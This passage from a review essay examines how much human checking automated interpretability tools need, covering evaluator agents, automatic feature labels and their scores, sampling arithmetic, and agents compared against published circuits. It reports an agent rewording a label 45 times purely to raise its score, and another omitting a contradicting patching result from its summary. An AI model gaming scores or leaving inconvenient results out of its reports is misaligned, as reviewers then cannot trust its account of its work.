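of sound items. A majority vote would cut the false alarms to less than 1%, but it would miss about 22% of real failures. These error rates are invented, since the study doesn't give any for single runs. With a majority vote, MechEvalAgent's overall agreement with the reviewers rose to 89.4%. It may have raised fewer false alarms, or it may have dropped real failures that the reviewers had also overlooked.

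For most checklist items, all three runs gave the same verdict in over 90% of projects. Bai and colleagues suggest that people look more closely where the runs differ. If all three runs fail an item, the reviewer can go straight to the line or number that the evaluator cites. If they split, the evidence or the checklist is probably ambiguous, and the reviewer has to read the code and decide. Items that pass all three runs could be checked only occasionally. The reviewer needs to see all three verdicts, because the any-run rule records a two-to-one split as a failure.

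This method wouldn't direct anyone to the mistakes that all three runs of the same model miss. In a project on multilingual instructions, the agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as though it held for the whole task. A human reviewer found that the value came from the translation task alone. MechEvalAgent didn't report this error, which under the any-run rule means that all three runs passed it. They would also have passed the other 19 failures that only people found. Someone has to check a sample of the unanimous passes too, or those errors will remain.

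The generalizability verdicts need the most human attention. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) acknowledged in an earlier post about the system, *MechEvalAgent*, that the component that writes its test questions "often misses the point". In the 2026 study, the evaluator sometimes checked only whether the early layers of a second model had a similar function, which the reviewers didn't accept as proof that a finding generalized.

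### How long it takes to check the evaluator's report

Bai and colleagues didn't report how long it takes to read MechEvalAgent's report and decide which verdicts to believe. Their reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's output from one run per project, but the paper gives hours only for the human evaluations. MechEvalAgent takes about 30 minutes, but this is machine time and shouldn't be substituted for the human hours.

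*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long it might take to check an evaluator's work. After a two-hour training session, three experts compared pairs of evaluations of AI agents, each consisting of a plan and code, and took 68 minutes per case on average. This is more work than reading one evaluator's report, since each case involved two evaluations as well as the agent's source code and traces. Still, it is slightly longer than the average human review of an agent replication, so checking an evaluator may take more than a few minutes.

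In a study of 36 papers in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who used an evaluation system's report spent 74.1% less time than when they worked independently, and found 9.4 issues per paper instead of 5.6. The system splits a paper into claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations and the code, which it runs where it can. Its report lists the flawed claims first and links each verdict to evidence, such as a passage or a line of code.

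The system also guards against the silent changes that were a problem for MechEvalAgent. When code won't run, it may repair package versions, file paths and launch settings, but it must leave the experiment unchanged and record every repair. A result counts only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim.

FactReview was not designed for interpretability, and its checks don't include replicating a study from a plan without seeing the results. The time it saves may not carry over to reviewing a claim about what an attention head does. That saving also depends on reviewers trusting the list they receive. In a separate test on 300 papers, the system labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported. A reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would save time but miss these.

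A reviewer given an accurate list of faults still has to decide which ones matter. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections but mixed them with minor complaints, and the research agents gave all of them similar weight. The agents supplied a script to reproduce every result, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments. The experts still rejected both papers, in one case partly because the traits under study seemed hand-picked. The AI self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Because both papers deserved rejection, these results don't show whether the AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected good research too.

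## Spot-checking feature labels

Checking a feature label takes far less time than checking a complete research project, but one SAE can have 16,384 features or more, and each needs a label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *DECODE* that researchers typically inspect only around a hundred by hand. Language models write the labels, and other language models score them. How many human hours this saves depends on how reliable the scores are.

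### How software writes and scores a label

Much of this work uses Delphi, an open-source tool released with *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). Delphi runs a model over a large body of text and records where each feature activates. A second language model receives 40 short passages with the activating tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and describes what they have in common. A scoring model then tests the description on a mixture of passages.

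The test treats the label as a classifier. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would have high recall, because it covers every passage that activates the feature, but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop". The label "stop after don't" would be precise but would miss "stop" after "won't".

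Two scores are common. In **detection**, the scoring model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, it sees passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, computing both costs a little over one cent per feature at 2024 prices.

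Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. The scores therefore partly reflect a label's quality, but they will often differ from a person's judgment of an individual label. The raters also judged labels only against input text. If a feature mainly influences the next word, their ratings could fail to reflect this, just as the scores do.

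### Fifty labels checked by hand

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They did this work in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They compared each label with a human-written one. A label failed if it broke any of five criteria, such as covering most of the feature's activations and having clear boundaries. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

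Seven of the 19 labels were too broad or too narrow. Delphi's label for feature 20 listed tokens at length but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the output. Feature 11 predicts that the next word will relate to applications, but Delphi described the preceding text. Two labels were false. One was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u", and the other was the preposition "on", for a feature that responds to nouns about television. The last three were accurate but hard to use. One used 89 words, listing days of the week and time ranges, to describe a feature that picks out dates and times in formal event announcements.

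These faults take different amounts of work to find. Anyone can see that an 89-word label is too long. To find the "u" pattern, a reviewer has to read a handful of passages and look at spelling as well as meaning. Reading more passages may never expose the mistake about feature 11, because the input text may fit Delphi's description well. To find that mistake, the reviewer has to look at which words the feature promotes, or steer the model with the feature and read what it writes.

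The 38% figure also depends on a strict standard. Without the three unclear labels it falls to 32%, and only 4% of the labels were plainly false. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria and judged the labels themselves, then built an agent to fix the faults they had found. Another team might have passed some of the labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne considered too broad.

### Why the most careful labels scored worst

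Unlike Delphi, the agent tests and revises its hypotheses, and it can steer the model. It costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so labelling all 16,384 features in this SAE would cost about $6,400 to $27,900. Five minutes of human labour costs more than $1.70 at wages above about $20 an hour, so the agent is still cheap by comparison.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts on 27 features. The experts could test prompts and steer the model. The embedding score in the table measures how similar the label's wording is to passages that activate the feature, compared with passages that don't.

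| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts came last on every score, and their label was the best for only one of the 27 features. The post's summary lists 58% for the experts against 82% and 84% for the other two, but the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages.

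Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, applied them poorly. For feature 1, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. It is hard to see how the additions could justify such a drop, because the label still covers "so far" and few random passages would contain either added phrase. Even if the additions were wrong, they should have lowered the score only slightly. Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, held up in manual tests but scored 30.5%, which is worse than guessing.

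The passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to look tidy, but weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An expert who tries to account for them ends up with a label full of qualifications, which the scoring model seems to handle badly. This also helps explain why Paulo and colleagues got a different result, with human labels scoring about as well as those from Llama and Claude. A person who writes a short summary of the examples probably gets a score similar to a model's.

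However, the experts wrote their labels to satisfy Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, so it isn't surprising that the pair preferred them. A test on people could settle whether the experts' labels are more useful. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test in which three annotators each judged 50 features. Given a label and two passages with similar meanings, they had to choose the passage that activated the feature. If people predicted activations better from the experts' labels than from Delphi's, the scoring model would be at fault, but if they did no better, the extra detail would be of doubtful value.

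The scores have a clearer problem with features that are about the model's output. For feature 11, the expert who identified the mechanism scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. A reviewer who approved every label above 80% would therefore accept Delphi's wrong label and reject the expert's correct one. About 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this type. Software could catch some of these errors with a different test. Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which steers the model with the feature and measures whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess. In their example, a feature makes the model write words about reputation, but its label described the input and had a detection score of only 0.6.

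Scores are even less reliable as a check when an agent has already used them to choose its label. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent reworded a label 45 times to try to gain two points, without running another experiment. The agent seldom used its steering tool because what it learned from steering could not raise its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Low scores can still help reviewers choose which labels to check, but a high score is a poor reason to skip one.

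### An agent that tests its labels on new prompts

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use a harder test. For each candidate label, their agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, then runs all 24 through the network and records the feature's activations. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, and two measures of how clearly the activations differ between the two sets of prompts. With GPT-4o mini, the process takes about three minutes and costs $0.006 per feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost less than $0.13 per feature with GPT-5.4.

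They report that a refined label outranked the original for about 80% of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which is close to what chance would produce. The agent produced up to four refined labels to rank against one original, and if all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. The original came first for 21% of features with Gemini and 17% with Claude (from only 60 features), close to the 20% expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first 37% of the time, so the refinements did worse than chance. Some individual labels clearly improved, but these results don't show that labels improve on average.

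The individual cases also show that a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate label. One feature responds to informal French, but its original label described knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, with no mention of French, and still got a detection F1 of 0.89. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both got perfect detection and fuzzing scores. Detection used only five passages of each kind, so a label could easily score well by chance. The agent flagged this feature as having several meanings, which may be right, but a person would have to read the passages to check.

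Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report no human ratings of the labels. They compare the agent's work with human work only for two neurons that other researchers had already found by hand. Elsewhere they relied on an AI judge, which cut 8,353 candidate features for five language families down to 69. A person spending five minutes on each feature could check all 69 in less than six hours, so a list this short doesn't need to be sampled.

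### How many labels a person has to check

For a whole SAE, a reviewer can check a random sample and estimate the error rate of the rest. If a share p of n sampled labels fail, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 19 failures in 50, the formula gives an interval of about 26% to 52%. With 114 failures in 300, the same 38% rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 44%. The formula assumes a random sample, but Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features. The order of features in an SAE is usually arbitrary, so this may not have biased the result much. The estimate applies to only one layer of one model.

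Suppose instead that a reviewer checks 300 random labels and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. With no failures in 100 labels, roughly the number researchers typically inspect, the bound is 3%.

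At an assumed five minutes per label, checking 300 labels takes 25 hours, compared with about 1,365 hours for all 16,384. The sample needed for a given bound barely depends on the total number of labels, so an SAE with 262,144 features would still need about 25 hours of checking, compared with almost 22,000 hours to check every label.

Bad labels take far less time to detect. If 38% of labels fail, the chance that ten random ones all pass is 0.62¹⁰, or less than 1%. A reviewer could therefore discover in under an hour that a set of labels doesn't meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's standard. Reviewers need the full 25 hours only when the labels are good enough that a bound near 1% is plausible.

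The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every bad label. If the reviewer catches only half, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 2% instead of 1%. Experienced people make such mistakes. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors rated features by hand and expected some errors, since they might be overconfident about a feature with several meanings or miss an abstract pattern that was hard to see in the examples.

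Even with a perfect reviewer, a spot-check only estimates the average error rate. If 1% of 16,384 labels are wrong, about 164 bad labels remain, and the sample does not show which ones. If a researcher then bases an account of a circuit on 20 of the labelled features, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those labels is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The researcher should check those 20 individually, which would take less than two hours at the same speed.

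### Choosing labels and passages

A simple random sample may include few features of the types where labels usually fail. A reviewer can instead divide the features into groups and sample each group separately. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted features by how much of their activation falls on a single token, which software can do without any human time. The best label's score averaged 91.6% for features with at least half their activation on one token, but only 76.7% for features with less than a tenth on any one token. Each group had only five features, and the scores have the faults described above.

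The reviewer then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the diffuse features make up a fifth of the SAE. The reviewer checks 100 of them and finds 40 failures, then checks 200 of the others and finds 20. The estimated overall failure rate is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

Adding up the failures would give a skewed rate of 60 out of 300, or 20%, because the sample deliberately contains too many diffuse features. Features about the output should also have their own group, but they are harder to pick out in advance because software would first have to measure how each feature affects the model's next word.

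The reviewer also needs passages from the whole range of activation strengths for every label in the sample. Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods and found that labels based only on the strongest examples were specific but missed much of what the feature responded to, while labels based on the full range could be too broad. A reviewer who reads only the strongest examples will tend to approve the narrow labels. Kim and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature's activating passages into four levels of strength and taking five from each. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a comparison of SAE designs, also gave its human raters examples from the full range. The reviewer also needs passages that don't activate the feature.

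The weaker examples are harder to judge. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested themselves on 56 features by trying to pick out the one passage in five that did not activate the feature. They were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored below 30% on about one feature in seven. Such a feature may have no good short label, and the reviewer can reasonably record that and move on. Mistakes about weak activations may also matter less, because a weakly active feature adds less of its direction to the model's activations.

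Another way to save time is to use confidence scores to choose which labels a person checks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests such a method on ordinary data-labelling tasks, such as image classification. The user sets a target error rate, and the method sends some of the AI's answers to a person, whose answers replace the AI's. Error rates generally stayed close to the target. The method's error-rate guarantee doesn't require accurate confidence scores, which would be useful here because detection scores are so unreliable. With poor scores, though, people would probably have to check many more labels. The experiments also had a reference answer for every item, whereas two experts may disagree about whether "so far" is an adequate feature label.

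### How long one check takes

The five minutes per label is an assumption. Studies in which people rate features usually report the number of features and raters, but rarely how long the ratings took. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that five raters judged 150 features from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another. A research team could therefore check a sample of 300, although those raters were mainly deciding whether a feature's strongest examples had any explanation.

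Kim and colleagues come closest to timing label checks. Three experts each spent about 120 minutes using DECODE, a visual tool for diagnosing bad labels, on an SAE with 16,384 features. That averages less than half a second per feature for each expert. The experts labelled a small number of features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest.

The tool first gives an expert 20 pairs of similar features, to check whether the SAE has split one concept arbitrarily. It then suggests 20 features whose labels may or may not fit, and 30 more for working out what went wrong. An expert who completed all of these made at least 70 judgements, averaging at most 1.7 minutes each. At that speed, 300 checks would take about eight and a half hours instead of 25. This estimate covers only inspecting prepared evidence, because the tool shows the passages, three competing labels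 and their scores on one screen. Writing new test prompts or steering the model would take longer.

The classifier also judges labels using only the automatic scores, the agreement between the three models that wrote the labels, and statistics about the feature's activations, so it is unlikely to catch a false label that scores well and that all three models support. The tool has categories for labels that miss a pattern in spelling or context, but none for a feature that is mainly about the output. Delphi's label for feature 11, which scored 85.5%, might well pass.

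The hand-labelled features can't be used to estimate the classifier's overall error rate either, because the tool selects typical examples first and then ones that are difficult for the classifier. Someone would have to check a separate random sample of the classifier's decisions, and the sampling arithmetic above would apply to that sample too.

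## Checking agent findings against published circuits

A circuit has a few dozen parts, where an SAE has thousands of features, and researchers have already published what each part does in some well-known circuits. Checking an agent's account of one of these circuits against the published one could make a new human review unnecessary. Good results on known circuits might also justify some trust in the agent's findings on unknown ones. Haklay and colleagues built an agent, tested it this way, and concluded that a good result means much less than it seems to.

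### Six circuits and two systems

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's findings with six published analyses. Two concern the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four explain how a model picks a year later than the one in the prompt, completes an acronym, recalls the colour of an object, or keeps track of which box holds which item. The agent studied one component at a time, and a later step grouped components that shared a function. The agent didn't have to find the circuits itself. Claude Opus 4.1 did the research, and GPT-5 judged how well the results matched the published ones.

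The agent made 14.2 tool calls per component on average. A simpler system that used the same model but wrote its explanation in a single pass did about as well. The starting measurements may have already contained most of the answer, the scoring may have been unable to measure what the extra experiments added, or both systems may have had some other source for the answer. Haklay and colleagues found signs of the last two.

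### When the published label is wrong

The comparison treats the published label as correct. One head in the test had the label "previous-token head", meaning it should attend to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that accurately described the head's usual behavior would lose marks for not matching the label.

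The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published account groups 40 attention heads together as "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it to the end of the text. Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 examples. Twenty-eight of them attended most strongly to the correct object in fewer than half the examples, and one did so in only 2%. For five heads, the word the output favoured most was a wrong object from the prompt in more than half the examples.

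The label is still useful as a description of the group. The prompts list several boxes and contain many other words, so a head that picks the right object 25% of the time does much better than chance, and 40 weak heads may together produce the right answer. But an agent that examines the heads one by one can describe a single head more accurately than the label does and still be marked wrong.

Discovering this also took human work. Haklay and colleagues noticed that the systems disagreed with the experts, then designed three analyses to test whether the heads fitted their label. Comparing an agent's findings with a published circuit saves review time only when the two agree.

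An agent that must find the circuit itself can also differ from the paper without being wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency, yet they worked about equally well on one another's prompts. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could also detect a real difference, since it found circuits that differed in both structure and behaviour in small models trained to follow two separate rules. Poor overlap with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has misunderstood the computation.

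### What a matching answer hides

In the published run on the Mary-and-John head, the agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts, which the single-pass system couldn't do. A score based on final explanations doesn't measure this testing.

Such a score can also hide a problem. In its final report on that head, the agent wrote that "patching doesn't transfer specific names". In the published account, the head copies the name it attends to, so patching in its activation from a sentence about other people should make one of those people's names more likely. Either the agent set up the patch badly or one of the two accounts is incomplete. The agent omitted this result from its closing summary and wrote only that the head identifies and promotes the recipient's name, which roughly fits the published label. A judge that compared only the summaries would probably accept it, but a person who read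 the evidence would want to recheck the patching experiment.

### Answers from memory

Haklay and colleagues also gave Claude the name of the Mary-and-John circuit and one example sentence, and asked it to describe the circuit from memory, without web access. Their table of the published circuit lists 18 heads in six groups. Claude put 16 of them in the right group, with the correct layer and head numbers. It left out the two heads that make the correct name less likely and added two wrong entries to another group. GPT-5 also recalled the circuit, but less accurately, and credited Anthropic with the discovery. The judge may therefore have known the expected answer as well as the researcher did.

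An evaluator who looked for copied phrases or suspiciously high scores would have found little sign that Claude already knew the published findings. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognized the task, and neither system reproduced the findings perfectly. Most of the explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, though in one exception the single-pass system called a head a "name mover".

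A model can also guess the published mechanism. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the box-tracking circuit, it said every time that it didn't recognize the circuit, then outlined a mechanism broadly consistent with the paper. To complete "Box F contains the", a model has to connect objects with boxes, find the box in question and copy its object, and anyone who knows how transformers work could suggest these steps. Agreement at this level of generality is little evidence that the agent ran a useful experiment.

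It is less clear how far the memorization problem extends. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that memorization is the greatest concern in tests that use published papers, since those papers are very likely in the training data. Agents with web access may also find the answer during the test. But *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the research questions from recent machine-learning papers, asked them to rediscover the findings, and found no strong evidence of systematic contamination when comparing results across the models' training cutoffs. The best agent's F1 score was below 50 out of 100.

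These results are compatible because the Mary-and-John circuit dates from 2022 and is one of the most discussed results in interpretability, while a typical conference paper from 2024 is discussed far less. The comparison method depends on well-studied circuits, of which there are few.

Asking an agent whether it recognizes a study doesn't show whether it already knew the finding. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested recognition by having the model name each paper's title, authors, journal and year from anonymized materials. The model got all four right for only 11.1% of papers, which the study treats as evidence against widespread recall. That may be reasonable for estimates from a particular dataset, which are hard to guess, but Claude's answer about the boxes shows that a model can fail to recognize a study and still produce something close to its conclusion.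 Khan and colleagues were more cautious and left the Mary-and-John task out of their benchmark.

### An experiment with corrupted evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. For each tool output r, they made a shuffled copy r′ and returned the mixture

(1 − α)r + αr′.

The agent sees the true result at α = 0 and only the shuffled one at α = 1. A model that only recited the published circuit would do equally well at every noise level. In three repeats on the Mary-and-John task, the accuracy of both the agent and the single-pass system hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7.

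The fall rules out pure recitation, but the flat part is harder to interpret. In one sentence from the published run, the head placed 0.87 of its attention on the correct name, Ryan. At α = 0.7, about 0.26 would stay on Ryan and 0.61 would move to whichever word the shuffle picked. From this sentence alone, the head would seem to attend to the wrong word. Over many sentences, though, independent shuffles would pick unrelated words, while the smaller peak would keep landing on the recipient. A careful analyst could still find this pattern, but so could a model that already knew where to look.

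The fall at high noise also doesn't show that memory played no part when the data were clean. A model might rely on what it remembers unless the measurements clearly contradict it. A better test would make the remembered answer wrong, for example by renumbering the heads so that "layer 9, head 9" refers to a different component. Testing on unpublished circuits would avoid the problem altogether.

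### Swapping heads instead of consulting a paper

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output largely unchanged. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the key and query weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, and the other exchanges the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

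dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the swap, P, and after it, Q. It compares each with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M).

The result is zero if the swap changes nothing, and its square root is known as the Jensen–Shannon distance.

The check then asks whether the agent's groups are tight. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

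s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which runs from −1 to 1. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, for example, the score is 0.2. A negative score means that the head is closer to some other group than to its own. Haklay and colleagues averaged the scores over all the heads in a circuit, using 40 example prompts per task.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average |
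|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The year-comparison task is missing, presumably because its published account has only one group of attention heads and a silhouette score needs at least two groups.

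The published groups beat random ones on every task, so the measure has some validity. But even the published groups score low, and for coloured objects they are barely distinct. The agent's average is close to zero on four tasks. Its best run beat the published groups on three tasks, which could mean that it found a better grouping or only that one of several noisy runs scored high by chance.

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether tighter groups agreed better with the published ones. On the original Mary-and-John circuit, the rank correlation was 0.739. This means that, if ties are ignored, the run with tighter groups agreed better with the published groups in about 87% of pairs. The correlation was weaker on three other tasks, from 0.318 to 0.506, and on Pythia-160M it was 0.034, little better than chance. These correlations are somewhat circular because they use the published groups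 as the standard, and the same study gives reasons to doubt those groups.

The measure takes little compute. Eighteen heads make 153 pairs, and two swaps per pair on each of 40 prompts come to 12,240 short runs of a small model. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say it doesn't address all the pitfalls they found. Its largest gap is that the score doesn't depend on how the agent describes the heads. An agent that grouped the three name-mover heads together and called them "punctuation heads" would get the same score as one that described them correctly. A single grouping also can't represent a head with several roles, and the published account of the box-tracking circuit lists one head under three.

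Swapping two attention heads can wrongly suggest that they share a function, or that they don't. *No Free Swap* (2026) swapped 80 individual heads between selected pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium, and none of the swaps changed the output much (the KL divergence stayed below 0.005). It seems unlikely that all 80 pairs had matching functions. Many heads may matter little on a given input, and two heads that contribute almost nothing will look interchangeable. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) found that attention heads in an image model depend on the processing that comes before them, so a head can perform badly in a new layer even though its function is useful there. A large change after a swap may therefore result from different earlier processing rather than a difference in function.

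### When a faithfulness score picks the worse circuit

Researchers more often check a circuit with a faithfulness score. They keep the circuit's connections, replace the signals on all the others, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. They used a score of this general type to expose the circuit that retained −4.2% of performance. A circuit like that is easy to reject, but an agent may also have to choose between two circuits that both score fairly well.

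Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score makes this choice correctly. They ran four automated discovery methods, up to 30 times each, on four tasks with published circuits, including Mary and John. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same task. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the negative KL divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer (or, for the year task, a valid later year). Both tests used "ordinary resampling", which replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts.

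In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the right answers less often. Most of these differences were small, and the average was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Each test prompt ran with three sets of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a gap of one point is three runs out of 300. The order of some of these pairs might well reverse on a new set of prompts.

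The two measures also assess different properties. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45, while circuit A gives "Mary" 0.95 and circuit B gives her 0.49. A matches the model's answer but has a KL divergence of about 0.69, whereas B gets the answer wrong with a divergence of about 0.007. B scores much better on faithfulness, arguably as it should, because its probabilities are much closer to the model's. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses. Their study therefore shows that choosing by faithfulness can select the circuit with worse behaviour, which is not necessarily the wrong mechanism.

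The problem was more serious when the researchers substituted average signals or zeros. The error rate for some methods rose above 40%, and for one method the circuits wrongly favoured when using zeros were worse by almost 12 points on average. An agent that chooses zeros because they are easy to code could therefore rank its circuits quite differently from one that uses signals from other prompts.

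Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the replacement, because it gives the circuit's components inputs they would never normally receive. When they restored some of the full model's original signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96. The search had many chances to succeed because it tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, but a reversal counted only if it also held on the separate test prompts.

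Their data give another reason not to assume a published circuit is correct. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the full model's answer on only 34% of test prompts, and circuits from three of the four automated methods did slightly better on average. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a related problem from early experiments. Good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with average signals, but a person had to look at the resulting circuits to notice that they were "qualitatively unsatisfying".

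### The work left for a reviewer

Where a good published account of a circuit exists, reviewers can compare an agent's descriptions with it instead of grading each one by hand. This comparison is more useful for catching broken agents than for approving good ones. If an agent gets the Mary-and-John circuit badly wrong although its underlying model can recite the answer, its tools or instructions probably need fixing. Even after a good result, reviewers still have to check everything the agent reports about new circuits.

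The swap measure could help a reviewer with ten runs on the same circuit decide which to read first, but the reviewer would still have to check whether each group's description is right. Reviewers can use faithfulness scores to discard circuits that plainly don't work, but when two candidates score within a few points of each other, someone should try different replacement signals before preferring either. Software can run those tests too, although a person still has to decide which replacement suits the task.

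None of these studies timed the remaining human work. Roughly estimated, 14.2 tool calls for each of 18 heads is about 256 calls. Reading them all would take more than four hours at an assumed one minute per call, compared with the 2.3 hours that Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent on an average open-ended project. A reviewer could save much of those four hours by reading only the experiments that each description relies on, if the agent identifies them.

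## Tests in which the correct answer is known

A published circuit is an imperfect reference for grading an agent's report, because the agent may have memorized it and some of its labels may be wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a network whose mechanism they have chosen, or by training a hidden behaviour into a model without telling the agent what it is. Checking a report then takes little time, because a person, or often a language model, only has to compare it with a short description written in advance. After enough reports, these comparisons give an error rate for the agent.

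The share of planted answers an agent gets right is some guide to how much review its other findings need. If it gets 95 of 100 right, a reviewer might check only a sample of its reports. If it gets 60 right, someone has to check each report before relying on it. Both conclusions hold only if the planted problems are about as hard as the real ones, which is difficult to establish.

### Circuits compiled from programs

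Khan and colleagues built the benchmark AgenticInterpBench from 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components in total. Each network carries out a short program, such as counting, sorting or flagging spam words. The networks come from an earlier project, which compiled the programs into transformer weights and then retrained the networks to look more like ordinary ones while keeping each component's role. Khan and colleagues traced each component to its step in the program and gave it one of five role tags and a short description.

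The agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and explains one component at a time. It has at most three attempts to find a hypothesis that passes the agent's own test, and it is given the list of tags only at the end.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
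| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the tags apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. An agent that gave every component the most common tag for its type would tag 104 of the 163 components correctly, or 64%, compared with 79% for the best result.

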